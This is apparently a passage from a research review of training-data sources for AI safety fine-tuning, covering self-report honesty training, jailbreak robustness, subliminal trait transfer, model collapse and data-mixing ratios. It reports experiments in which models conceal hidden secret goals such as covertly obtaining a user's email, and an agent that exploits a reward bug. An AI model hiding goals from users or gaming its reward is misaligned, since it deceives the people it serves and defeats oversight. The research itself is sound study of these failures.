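Outside data has worked better than self-generated data in some comparisons. Training on STAR-1 made R1-Distill-8B safer than training on the model's own answers did, and early in preference training, Zephyr improved more with varied outside answers than with its own. An experiment on honesty provides the clearest evidence for using outside data.

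### Admitting mistakes the model never makes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. It uses SFT on short dialogues to make a model more honest about itself. In each dialogue, a user asks a factual question, the assistant answers truly or falsely, and the user asks whether the answer was true. The assistant's second reply is always honest. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 such dialogues, half of them with false answers. They then gave the original and trained models tasks with a secret goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told them to keep the goal confidential. When asked about the goal afterwards, the original model never admitted it and the trained model nearly always did.

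The method also teaches the model to give false answers, so it makes more factual errors. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid this by using errors that GPT-4.1 already makes. They sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and kept the questions that the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. One training set used wrong answers from these samples (own errors), and the other used wrong options that the model never chose (foreign errors). Both sets had the same questions, format and phrasing. They call the two sets on-policy and off-policy, although they collected both before training began.

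In the first test, the researchers wrote a right or wrong answer into the dialogue as the model's own and used a system prompt to tell the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. The score is the percentage of wrong answers the model disowned minus the percentage of right answers it disowned. The table gives this score and the results of two further tests.

| Test | Untrained | Own errors | Foreign errors |
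|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score under pressure to conceal | about 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Errors on factual questions that the untrained model got right | 9% or about 0% | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects wrong answers that it would give itself | not reported | 47% | 27% |
| Rejects wrong answers that it never gives | not reported | 89% | 89% |

Without the system prompt, all three models readily admitted wrong answers. The gap between the trained models was larger on tasks less like the training data, in which the model acted as a tutor while secretly trying to get the user's email address or send them to a link. The foreign-error model scored near the maximum for admitting the hidden goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions.

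The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, essentially 0% in the introduction and 9% with the results. The test used only questions that this model had answered correctly, so its error rate would be 0% if the researchers counted those same answers and probably higher if they sampled new ones. Relative to the 9% baseline, accuracy fell by two percentage points after training on the model's own errors and by 39 after training on errors from other sources.

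Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty and found support for neither. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes, so admitting them does not teach it to confess. They compared two sets of the model's own errors, one with answers that made up 13% of its samples on average and one with answers that made up 65%. After training on either set, the model admitted hidden goals at nearly the same rate, well below the rate for foreign errors. This does not rule out belief as the cause, because even the 13% set used answers that the model sometimes gives. The questions also seem to have been harder than those in the main comparison, since a wrong answer that makes up 65% of the samples leaves at most 35% for the right one.

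The second explanation was that the model learns a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers. If so, training on its own errors should leave it less likely to reject errors from other sources, but both models rejected 89% of those.

An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues suggests another explanation. When they trained only on the second reply and left the false answer as context, the model revealed no details of its hidden goals. Adding an instruction to answer falsely partly restored the effect. The model may therefore need to practise saying something it knows is false and then admitting it. Errors from other sources provide that practice, but errors on questions where the model is unsure may not. This would also explain why more honesty came with more factual errors.

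All of these results come from GPT-4.1, and Chaurasia and colleagues mostly used one random seed. The first test had only 100 questions. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap, but another training run might give a different one. The model can only confess by ignoring a system prompt, so training that makes it less obedient to system prompts could also make it confess more. Li and colleagues found that their training reduced how often the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user request from 72% to 61%, though they doubt that this is the main reason for the confessions.

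A developer could avoid the factual errors by training a separate copy of the model on errors it did not make itself and using that copy only for audits. Li and colleagues used such a copy to answer questions about the original model's transcripts. It detected hidden goals slightly less well than before and revealed fewer details, but still did far better than the untrained model. For a model that talks to users, training on its own errors may be better, because the version trained that way was more willing to admit the mistakes it would really make.

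### Answers from people, one model or several

Few studies compare all three kinds of source on the same prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, did so with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary questions and instructions with human-written answers. In one version, they replaced every answer with one from a Llama 3.1 model. In another, Llama and three other models of similar size each answered a quarter of the prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these datasets with LoRA. For the 8B model, the Llama-only answers were self-generated. None of the data was designed to teach safety, so the experiment measures how well existing safeguards survive fine-tuning.

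The 8B model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on people's. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured the original model's perplexity on the trained model's answers. It averaged 1.30 before training, 1.26 after training on the model's own answers, 1.38 after training on the mixture and 2.68 after training on human answers. They describe the drop from 1.30 to 1.26 as a narrowing of the output, but it is very small. The higher values could mean that the answers had become more varied or simply less like the original model's. On direct measures, training on several sources preserved variety of wording better than training on one, with no significant difference in variety of meaning.

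To test the safeguards, they inserted 40 harmful requests into 28 jailbreak templates. A Llama-70B judge rated each answer's harmfulness and quality from 1 to 5, and they defined the "danger zone" as answers scoring at least 4 on both. Of all the answers from the untrained 8B model and its three trained versions, 39.4% were in the danger zone, and the version trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of those. If every version answered every prompt, about 57% of that version's answers were in the danger zone, compared with an average of about 33% for the other three. Training on human answers also weakened the safeguards, but many of the resulting harmful answers were of poor quality and so less useful to an attacker.

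The 70B model, by contrast, produced fewer dangerous outputs when trained on its own answers than when trained on the 8B model's. When several models supplied the data, larger source models led to more dangerous outputs. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may follow conflicting safety policies, but their mixtures also varied in style, so they could not isolate the cause. The sources also differed in length, with human answers averaging 79 tokens and model-written ones 243.

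Human data had a clearer benefit when the trained models acted as judges, which matters to developers who let a model grade its own safety data. Schaffelder and Gatt asked each model to choose between summaries of news articles and measured how much more it preferred its own, on average, than those by other models and people. Before training, the 8B model favoured its own by 0.258, on a scale where 0 means no bias. Training on its own answers reduced this to 0.193, the mixture to 0.159 and human answers to −0.013. But after training on human answers, the 8B model chose every writer's summaries about half the time, so it may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad. The 70B result is more convincing because the model's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.238 to 0.060 while it still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones.

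### Behaviour that the model lacks

Developers cannot filter a model's responses for an answer it never gives. Li and colleagues asked the untrained GPT-4.1 about its hidden goals roughly 800 times, and it never confessed. Writing an earlier confession into the dialogue as if the model had made it did not help. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details of its hidden goals without any training, so a developer could collect honest answers from that model much more easily.

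A model that doesn't show the desired behaviour under one prompt sometimes shows it under another. For example, GPT-4.1 readily admitted wrong answers when no system prompt told it to conceal them. A developer could sample those admissions and pair them with prompts that demand concealment, as consistency training does with jailbreaks. Missing knowledge is harder to work around. If a model doesn't know a local helpline's number, the number has to come from a person or a better-informed model.

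### Traits hidden in the data

Self-generated data can pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the text. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the copy then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

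ThinkSafe produces its data through the same steps, but with a refusal instruction instead of the one about cats. If that instruction also had unintended effects on the model, they could pass to the student even if every answer looked safe. A frozen copy of the student with no extra instruction poses less risk, because it has no traits that the student lacks.

The theory explains why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified case shows how. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ produces the trait. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the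 outputs with respect to the parameters. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait. If the student started from different parameters, its derivatives would differ and the product could be positive or negative.

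Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to test how much the shared start matters in practice. They counted how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and measured how much the animal's probability rose in those runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
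| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but it is much stronger with one. In OLMo, another model family, the effect was again largest when the whole pretrained model was shared. However, sharing only the initial parameters produced no larger an effect than sharing neither the initial parameters nor the pretraining data.

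Using a different model as the teacher gives less protection against trait transfer in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Filtering the text would not remove the preference, because the teacher's token probabilities also carry it.

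The effect also depends on the training method and the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one LoRA setting, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test included the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters (full fine-tuning). In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also typically found no transfer with full fine-tuning, but strong transfer with LoRA or with penalties that limit how far the model adapts. However, Tang and colleagues got some transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. Methods that developers use to limit forgetting, including the LoRA training in ThinkSafe, may therefore make hidden traits more likely to transfer.

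Most of this evidence concerns favourite animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and no meaningful transfer of the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans. The risk to safety training is plausible, but these experiments do not show how large it is.

### Training on the same model's output again and again

Repeated self-training can narrow the range of a model's outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's refusals include a helpline number, and each round of training uses 100 sampled refusals and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The first 100 refusals have a 37% chance of including no helpline number, in which case the model never gives one again. This kind of degradation over successive rounds is called model collapse. Filtering the samples may only delay it. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a constant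 number of reward-filtered answers per round first improved and then got worse, while increasing the number each round generally gave steadier progress.

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculate how much weight fresh real data should get. Each round provides $n$ new real observations and $m$ synthetic ones from the previous round's model. The real data get a total weight of $w$ and the synthetic data $1-w$, and all earlier data are gone. When the task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution with total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after round $t$ is

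$$E_t=w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\left(E_{t-1}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term is the sampling error of the real data. The second contains the previous model's error and the extra error from sampling that model. If $w=0$, the error grows by $\sigma^2/m$ every round, so three rounds with $m=n$ quadruple it. For any positive $w$, setting $E_t=E_{t-1}$ and writing $k=n/m$ gives the long-run error:

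$$E_\infty=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{w^2+k(1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}.$$

The derivative is zero when $w^2=k(1-w)$, so the best weight is

$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}.$$

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, $w^*$ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The condition $w^2=k(1-w)$ also means that each synthetic example should count $w^*$ times as much as a real one. The long-run error is then $w^*\sigma^2/n$, or 38% lower than with the latest real data alone. Pooling the two sets without weighting would lower it by 33%, so the exact weight makes little difference here. It matters more when synthetic examples far outnumber real ones. With ten synthetic examples for every real one, the best real weight is 0.27, which lowers the error by 73%, compared with 48% for pooling.

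He and colleagues derive the same weight for large samples in generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and for estimating a distribution directly. In simulations and in tests on income data, the error was lowest at a weight near 0.62 when the two amounts were equal.

The calculation's assumptions fit safety fine-tuning poorly. In the calculation, synthetic data help because they preserve information from earlier real data that are no longer available, for example because privacy law required their deletion. But a developer can usually keep human-written safety answers, and keeping $T$ rounds of them would reduce the error to $\sigma^2/(nT)$. The calculation also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, so synthetic data have sampling error but no systematic bias. This would be false if a safety judge accepted the wrong refusals. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024)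 concludes that if the synthetic distribution is shifted from the real one, the best weight on synthetic data in a single round of training goes to zero.

He and colleagues also assume that the learner can tell real data from synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, call this assumption unrealistic for text from the web, though a developer who assembles a fine-tuning set normally knows where each part came from. They study a learner that keeps all its data and treats every example the same. For a Gaussian distribution, they prove that the estimates still converge to the truth if a fixed share of each new batch, however small, is real. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. A small but steady supply of human-written answers might therefore prevent collapse in the long run but not be enough for good results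 after a few rounds.

### What would a distance between distributions detect?

A distance measure would most easily detect behaviour that is missing from the source. If the target includes confessions and the source never does, the KL divergence from target to source is infinite. A distance measure also detects narrowing if the developer compares each round's answers with the original human data. If the developer compares them only with the previous round's answers, the distance could be small every time even as the narrowing accumulates.

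In the honesty experiment, choosing the data closest to the model's own output would have meant choosing the wrong source. GPT-4.1 never gave the foreign errors in ten samples, so they were further from its output than its own errors, but it learned far more from them about confessing under pressure. A measure of distance from the target would not have separated the two sets either if it only recorded whether answers were correct and confessions honest. Perplexity did predict which of Schaffelder and Gatt's datasets would change the 8B model's output most, but the version trained on the closest data was especially prone to dangerous answers.

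Subliminal learning is even harder to detect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared the probability of the same training sequences under biased and neutral instructions. On average, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the total difference in a sequence, so an average over all tokens could easily hide it. Even a distance measure sensitive enough to register the difference would give the same result for every student trained on the data. But the same lists of numbers can give one student a new preference and leave another almost unchanged, depending on the student's starting parameters and how the developer trains it.

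## What mixing ratios have worked in reinforcement learning and distillation?

In reinforcement learning and newer forms of distillation (training a student model to imitate a teacher), the learner generates part of its own data during training. The mixing ratio therefore also determines how often the learner trains in situations its own mistakes create rather than ones a teacher gets into.

### How small errors compound

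An expert driver stays in the lane, so a learner that only copies expert driving gets no examples of steering back from the verge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's average chance of departing from the expert at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $J$ the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

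$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

The first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later step is a mistake too, which is why $T$ appears twice.

Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task where the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

The formula fits a task with two possible outputs, in which one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With a mistake probability of $\epsilon=0.001$ per step, a sequence of 100 steps contains about 4.7 wrong outputs on average, and a sequence of 500 steps contains about 92. If mistakes did not carry over, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.5.

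Training in the situations the learner itself reaches can make the extra task loss grow linearly with the number of steps $T$. The extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in those situations and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For $u=5$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and 500 steps, that is 2.5, compared with 250 under the first bound. This comparison is slightly too favorable to the second method, because an error rate of 0.001 may be much harder to reach in situations that result from the learner's own mistakes. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

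The DAgger algorithm starts with the expert's own runs. The learner then acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner is retrained on the old and new data together. After ten rounds of equal size, the expert's own runs make up a tenth of the data, although the expert has supplied every label.

For a language model, a step is a token, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far. A model trained only on clean refusals gets no practice at stopping after it has started to comply.

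### When is plain imitation enough?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary imitation can often avoid the quadratic growth. They study the same log-probability loss that SFT uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{learner})\le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

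where $J$ is now a reward, $R$ is the largest total reward for one run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If each step earns a reward, $R$ grows in proportion to length. If a judge scores each answer once, $R=1$ and length drops out. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.014 for answers of 50 tokens or 5,000.

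This is consistent with the older result, which takes the error per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead measure how often a whole run contains at least one departure from the expert. For example, an error rate of 0.001 per token means that about 39% of 500-token answers contain a departure. When the same parameters are used at every step, as in a language model, their limit on that percentage depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length, so the error per step has to shrink as runs get longer. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can do better in every case.

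The result assumes the learner can copy the expert exactly. A small student usually can't copy a large teacher that well, so a persistent error at each step can do more harm as answers get longer. In the experiments, length made no difference for a simulated walker or an Atari game. But on a task of closing brackets in the right order, the learner fell further behind the expert as sequences grew, because longer sequences needed a more complex network.

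Experts are harder to imitate when their responses vary, which matters for refusals that many people wrote in their own words. The error then falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The same is true of methods that query the expert, so the slower rate doesn't favor either approach.

Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem that gives a better argument for training on the learner's own runs. The expert's first move is too complicated to learn from a few examples, but correcting a bad first move is easy. DAgger solves the problem in a handful of episodes, while the number of episodes pure imitation needs grows with the complexity of the first move. They admit the example is contrived, but safety training might resemble it, because reproducing every way a person opens a refusal is hard, while stopping after a bad opening is simple.

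### How many demonstrations should an agent replay?

Before language models, researchers tested mixing ratios on games and robots. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world where the agent gets almost no reward until it completes a long sequence of actions. In one task, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a plinth, use the ball to open a door and collect an apple. They recorded 100 human demonstrations per task and varied the demonstration ratio, the probability that a training sequence comes from a person rather than from the agent's own experience.

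The experiments covered four non-zero demonstration ratios on six tasks, with five random seeds each. The best ratio was 1/256 on four tasks, and on the other two all four ratios worked about equally well. With 32 sequences per batch, 1/256 means one human sequence in every eight batches, but without any demonstrations the agent never earned a positive reward on any task. Demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by guiding exploration. Long before they could solve a block-pushing task, agents with demonstrations moved the blocks far more often than agents without them.

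A low ratio also means that the agent repeats the same 100 demonstrations less often, so the result may reflect overfitting more than a general advantage of the agent's own data. The number of demonstrations also mattered. On one task, the agent failed with 100 demonstrations but succeeded on every seed with 130.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used a very different ratio, taking half of each batch from old data and half from the agent's new experience. They tested the method on 21 tasks, including simulated hands, mazes and walking robots, and varied the ratio on a few of them. Performance was not very sensitive to the ratio, although using only old data worked badly. Using 25% old data slightly improved the final result on a walking task but made learning slower and less reliable where rewards were rare.

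The two ratios probably differ because the agents had different amounts of experience. Gulcehre and colleagues trained for at least 10 billion steps, so their agents generated plenty of their own data. Ball and colleagues trained on their mazes for 300,000 steps, so their agents relied more on old data. A fixed half-and-half split also doesn't account for which records are useful, and *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) proposes actively choosing which ones to use.

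Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested whether an agent already trained on old data still needs it during fine-tuning. On a simulated kitchen task, they made old data 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch. The less they kept, the worse the agent did at first. With none, two of three standard methods fell to a success rate near zero and never recovered. But keeping old data also slowed later learning and lowered final performance.

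Their solution was to let a frozen copy of the pretrained agent act for 5,000 steps, then train only on those steps and new experience. This worked better than starting with the same number of records from the old dataset. On a real robot inserting pegs, success rose from 13 out of 20 trials to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes. A method that mixed in the old data scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes, but it had no pretrained agent to start from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the data.

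The early collapse happened because the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward, became far too low for unfamiliar actions. GRPO has no value function, so language models trained with it should not fail in this way.

### What must the old data contain?

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, work out when a mixture of old and new data is guaranteed to help. Each old record must include the reward as well as the situation, the action and the next situation. The records must also cover some good policy, though bad behaviour may be mixed in. For a policy $\pi$ and old data $\nu$, they measure coverage by

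$$C_\pi=\max\left\{0,\ \max_f\frac{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_h(f)]}{\sqrt{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e_h(f)^2]}}\right\}.$$

Here $f$ is any value function the learner might adopt, and $e_h(f)$ is its error at step $h$, which is the reward plus the value of the best next action, minus the value $f$ gives the current action. A large $C_\pi$ means that some $f$ can have small errors on the old data but large errors under $\pi$. In a one-step problem, $C_\pi^2$ is at most the second moment $d_2$ of the importance weights. It can be much smaller, because it excludes differences between the old data and $\pi$'s data that don't affect any value function's error. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $C_\pi^2$, so doubling $C_\pi$ quadruples it.

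The proof also assumes that the value functions can represent the exact result of looking one step ahead, and that the environment has a simple structure. Both assumptions are hard to check for a language model. In practice, the method worked well even with poor data. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it used 100,000 old records and learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for the game. The hybrid method still worked when half the records came from random play, which made pure imitation fail completely.

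Song and colleagues advise including old data in every update, in about the same amount as new data, to avoid forgetting. Their hybrid learner starts with no knowledge, so the old data are its only information about the good policy. Zhou and colleagues give seemingly opposite advice for a learner that has already absorbed the old data in pretraining. A language model that has been through SFT on safety data is closer to Zhou and colleagues' learner.

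Ordinary refusal datasets would suit the hybrid method poorly because they contain only approved answers and no rewards. A dataset of scored safe and unsafe answers would suit it much better.

### How much text should the student write?

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied DAgger's idea to language models in a method they call generalized knowledge distillation. It minimises

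$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{fixed data}}\big[D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\big],$$

where $D$ compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each next token, $p_T$ and $p_S$, and $\lambda$ is the share of text that the student writes. The teacher sets the target in both terms. Unlike SFT on self-generated answers, the method doesn't simply make the student's text more likely, and it can correct a bad sentence at the token where it went wrong.

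The students were T5 models of 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. The students wrote none, half or all of the training text ($\lambda=0$, 0.5 and 1). On news summaries, using half or all student-written text consistently beat using none. On English-German translation and school mathematics problems, using only student-written text was best. A further test on the mathematics problems varied the student's share in smaller steps, and accuracy generally rose with that share from 25% upwards. Training on student-written text also needed fewer prompts. With 5% of the news articles and no reference summaries, it beat standard distillation on the full dataset.

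These students were far smaller than their teacher, which is when imitation theory gives the most reason to expect a benefit. They had also already been through SFT, because a teacher's feedback on incoherent text is of little use. OPSA, Fu and colleagues' safety method, corresponds to $\lambda=1$ with an instructed copy of the student as the teacher.

The teacher can score the student's text before it is finished, and *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) uses this to train on partial answers in financial reasoning. Safety training on partial answers could take much less compute, since the first few tokens mostly determine whether the model complies or refuses.

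Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with a reward for factually consistent summaries. More weight on distillation brought the summaries closer to human-written ones but reduced the gain in consistency. A developer who combined a safety reward with distillation from a teacher, to preserve general ability, would also have to choose how much weight to give each.

### Expert answers among the model's own attempts

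A model that never solves a problem gets no useful signal from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds an expert's solution to those attempts. For each of 45,000 mathematics problems, GRPO compares a group of eight answers, made up of one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 and seven attempts by the model. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

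The expert's influence therefore falls as the model improves, although its share of the group stays at one in eight:

| Model's correct attempts, out of seven | Advantage of the expert's solution | Its share of all positive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.125 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | none |

These shares ignore length. Every token counts equally, so a long expert solution has more influence than the table suggests.

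A proper importance weight would divide the model's probability for each expert token by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1 so they could use existing solutions without R1's probabilities. As in DFT, the weight is then the model's probability $p$, so the model learns little from the tokens it gives the lowest probability. Its answers also quickly lost variety. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which raises the limit on the gradient from 0.0099 to 0.082 at $p=0.01$ and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.069 at $p=0.5$.

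LUFFY scored on average 6.4 points higher than earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics benchmarks, and over 6.2 points higher on tests outside mathematics. Part of the gain presumably comes from R1's knowledge, which the earlier methods did not use. Llama-3.1-8B benefited most clearly. It could learn from its own attempts only on simplified problems, but with expert solutions it learned at every level of difficulty.

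CHORD, the method in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), lowers the weight on expert data from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then keeps it there. The paper compares this schedule with several fixed weights and concludes that a fixed weight may do no better than reinforcement learning without expert data, or even worse. CHORD also weights individual expert tokens, which the paper describes as crucial. Imitating an expert's long reasoning helped with mathematics but could harm tool use.

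### What carries over to safety?

None of these experiments measured attack success or over-refusal, so their ratios are at best starting points. The experiments also used rewards that a program could check. Even so, in one of the 3D tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues' agent earned its reward by exploiting a bug that no demonstrator had used. A safety judge is much easier to fool than a program that compares a number with the right answer.

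In LUFFY's scheme, errors by the judge would also change the source weights. If the judge wrongly accepted six of the model's seven unsafe answers, a good refusal from an outside source would have an advantage of 0.125, the same as each unsafe answer that passed.

Exploration is less of a problem for safety than for the 3D tasks, because most models refuse at least some of the time. If a model answers a prompt safely 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 94% chance of including a safe answer. If it does so 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%. Adding one outside refusal to a group of unsafe answers would give the model a contrast to learn from, but it would matter little on prompts the model already handles. This suggests setting the share of outside data for each prompt based on the model's current rate of safe answers, instead of using a fixed ratio or schedule.

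Dropping outside answers later in training is also less risky than dropping a robot's old data. The robot may never return to the situations in that data, whereas a developer can keep every harmful prompt and replace only the answers.

The exception is text that the model no longer writes. Once it refuses reliably, its own responses will almost never include a partial harmful answer, so on-policy training stops teaching it to break off partway through one. An attacker can still prefill the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. To cover this case, a developer could keep a small share of harmful openings from other sources throughout training and have a safe teacher supply the target for the tokens that follow.

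## How large a share of the training mix should safety data have?

An early and influential answer, from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), was that a few per cent is enough. The study added a small number of safety examples to ordinary instruction-tuning data. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and the data included no harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that over-refusal increased in the same study beyond 2,000 safety examples. Researchers have since found datasets that make a model less safe even at 1% of the mix, and others that can make up half of it.

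### Ten per cent of self-generated data

*GR-SAP* addresses the case where a developer fine-tunes an already safe model on an ordinary task such as mathematics. This often weakens the model's refusals even when the task data are harmless. Mixing in the model's original safety data would help, but companies rarely publish it, so the method uses the model to generate a substitute.

The developer tells the model that it once refused a specific request over concerns about a topic such as theft, and asks it to repeat that request. The developer also writes the first words of the reply, up to an opening quotation mark, and the model continues by inventing a request. Repeating this 512 times for each of 38 topics gives 19,456 requests. Filters then remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests and those with extreme perplexity. The model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard flags the unsafe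 answers, usually fewer than 10%. For each flagged answer, the developer tells the model that the request is harmful and replaces the answer with the resulting refusal. If there are enough of these refusals, they make up half of the safety data in the mix.

In the main comparison, safety data made up 10% of a fixed total number of training examples. The table gives the harmful score (the percentage of unsafe answers), averaged over five tasks and four safety test sets.

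| Safety data in the mix | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| Self-generated | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, and the researchers had already removed the answers labelled unsafe from both. Of the four models, only OLMo2 has public safety training data. OLMo2 scored 0.60 with that data in the mix, about the same as with self-generated data.

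The model's authorship explains less of this success than it appears to in the table. Training Llama 3 on its own unfiltered answers gave a score of 5.91, barely better than using no safety data. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the score to 4.99, still worse than Aegis, while replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58. Most of the benefit therefore came from refusals to requests that the model had been answering. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal, and WildGuard both selected the answers to revise and judged the final models.

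A 10% share of safety data worked best among the shares tested between 0 and 30%. For Llama 3 trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the harmful score on WildJailbreak prompts was 22.88 without safety data and 0.86 with 10%. It rose to 8.07 as the share approached 30%. On a harder mathematics dataset, the score rose from 0.62 to 4.54 over the same range.

### The same one per cent can help or harm

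In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the share at about 1%, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per mix, and varied only which safety examples they used. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent. "Own wording" means that the model rewrote the dataset's answers before being trained on them.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
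|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, own wording | 21.5 | 35.4 | 82.2 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, own wording | 12.2 | 20.7 | 39.9 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

The rows with the model's own wording nearly isolate the effect of the data source, because the share of safety data stays the same and only the answers change. On all three models, self-generated wording was better than the original BeaverTails answers but worse than the original Aegis ones, so whether self-generated data are the better choice depends on what they replace.

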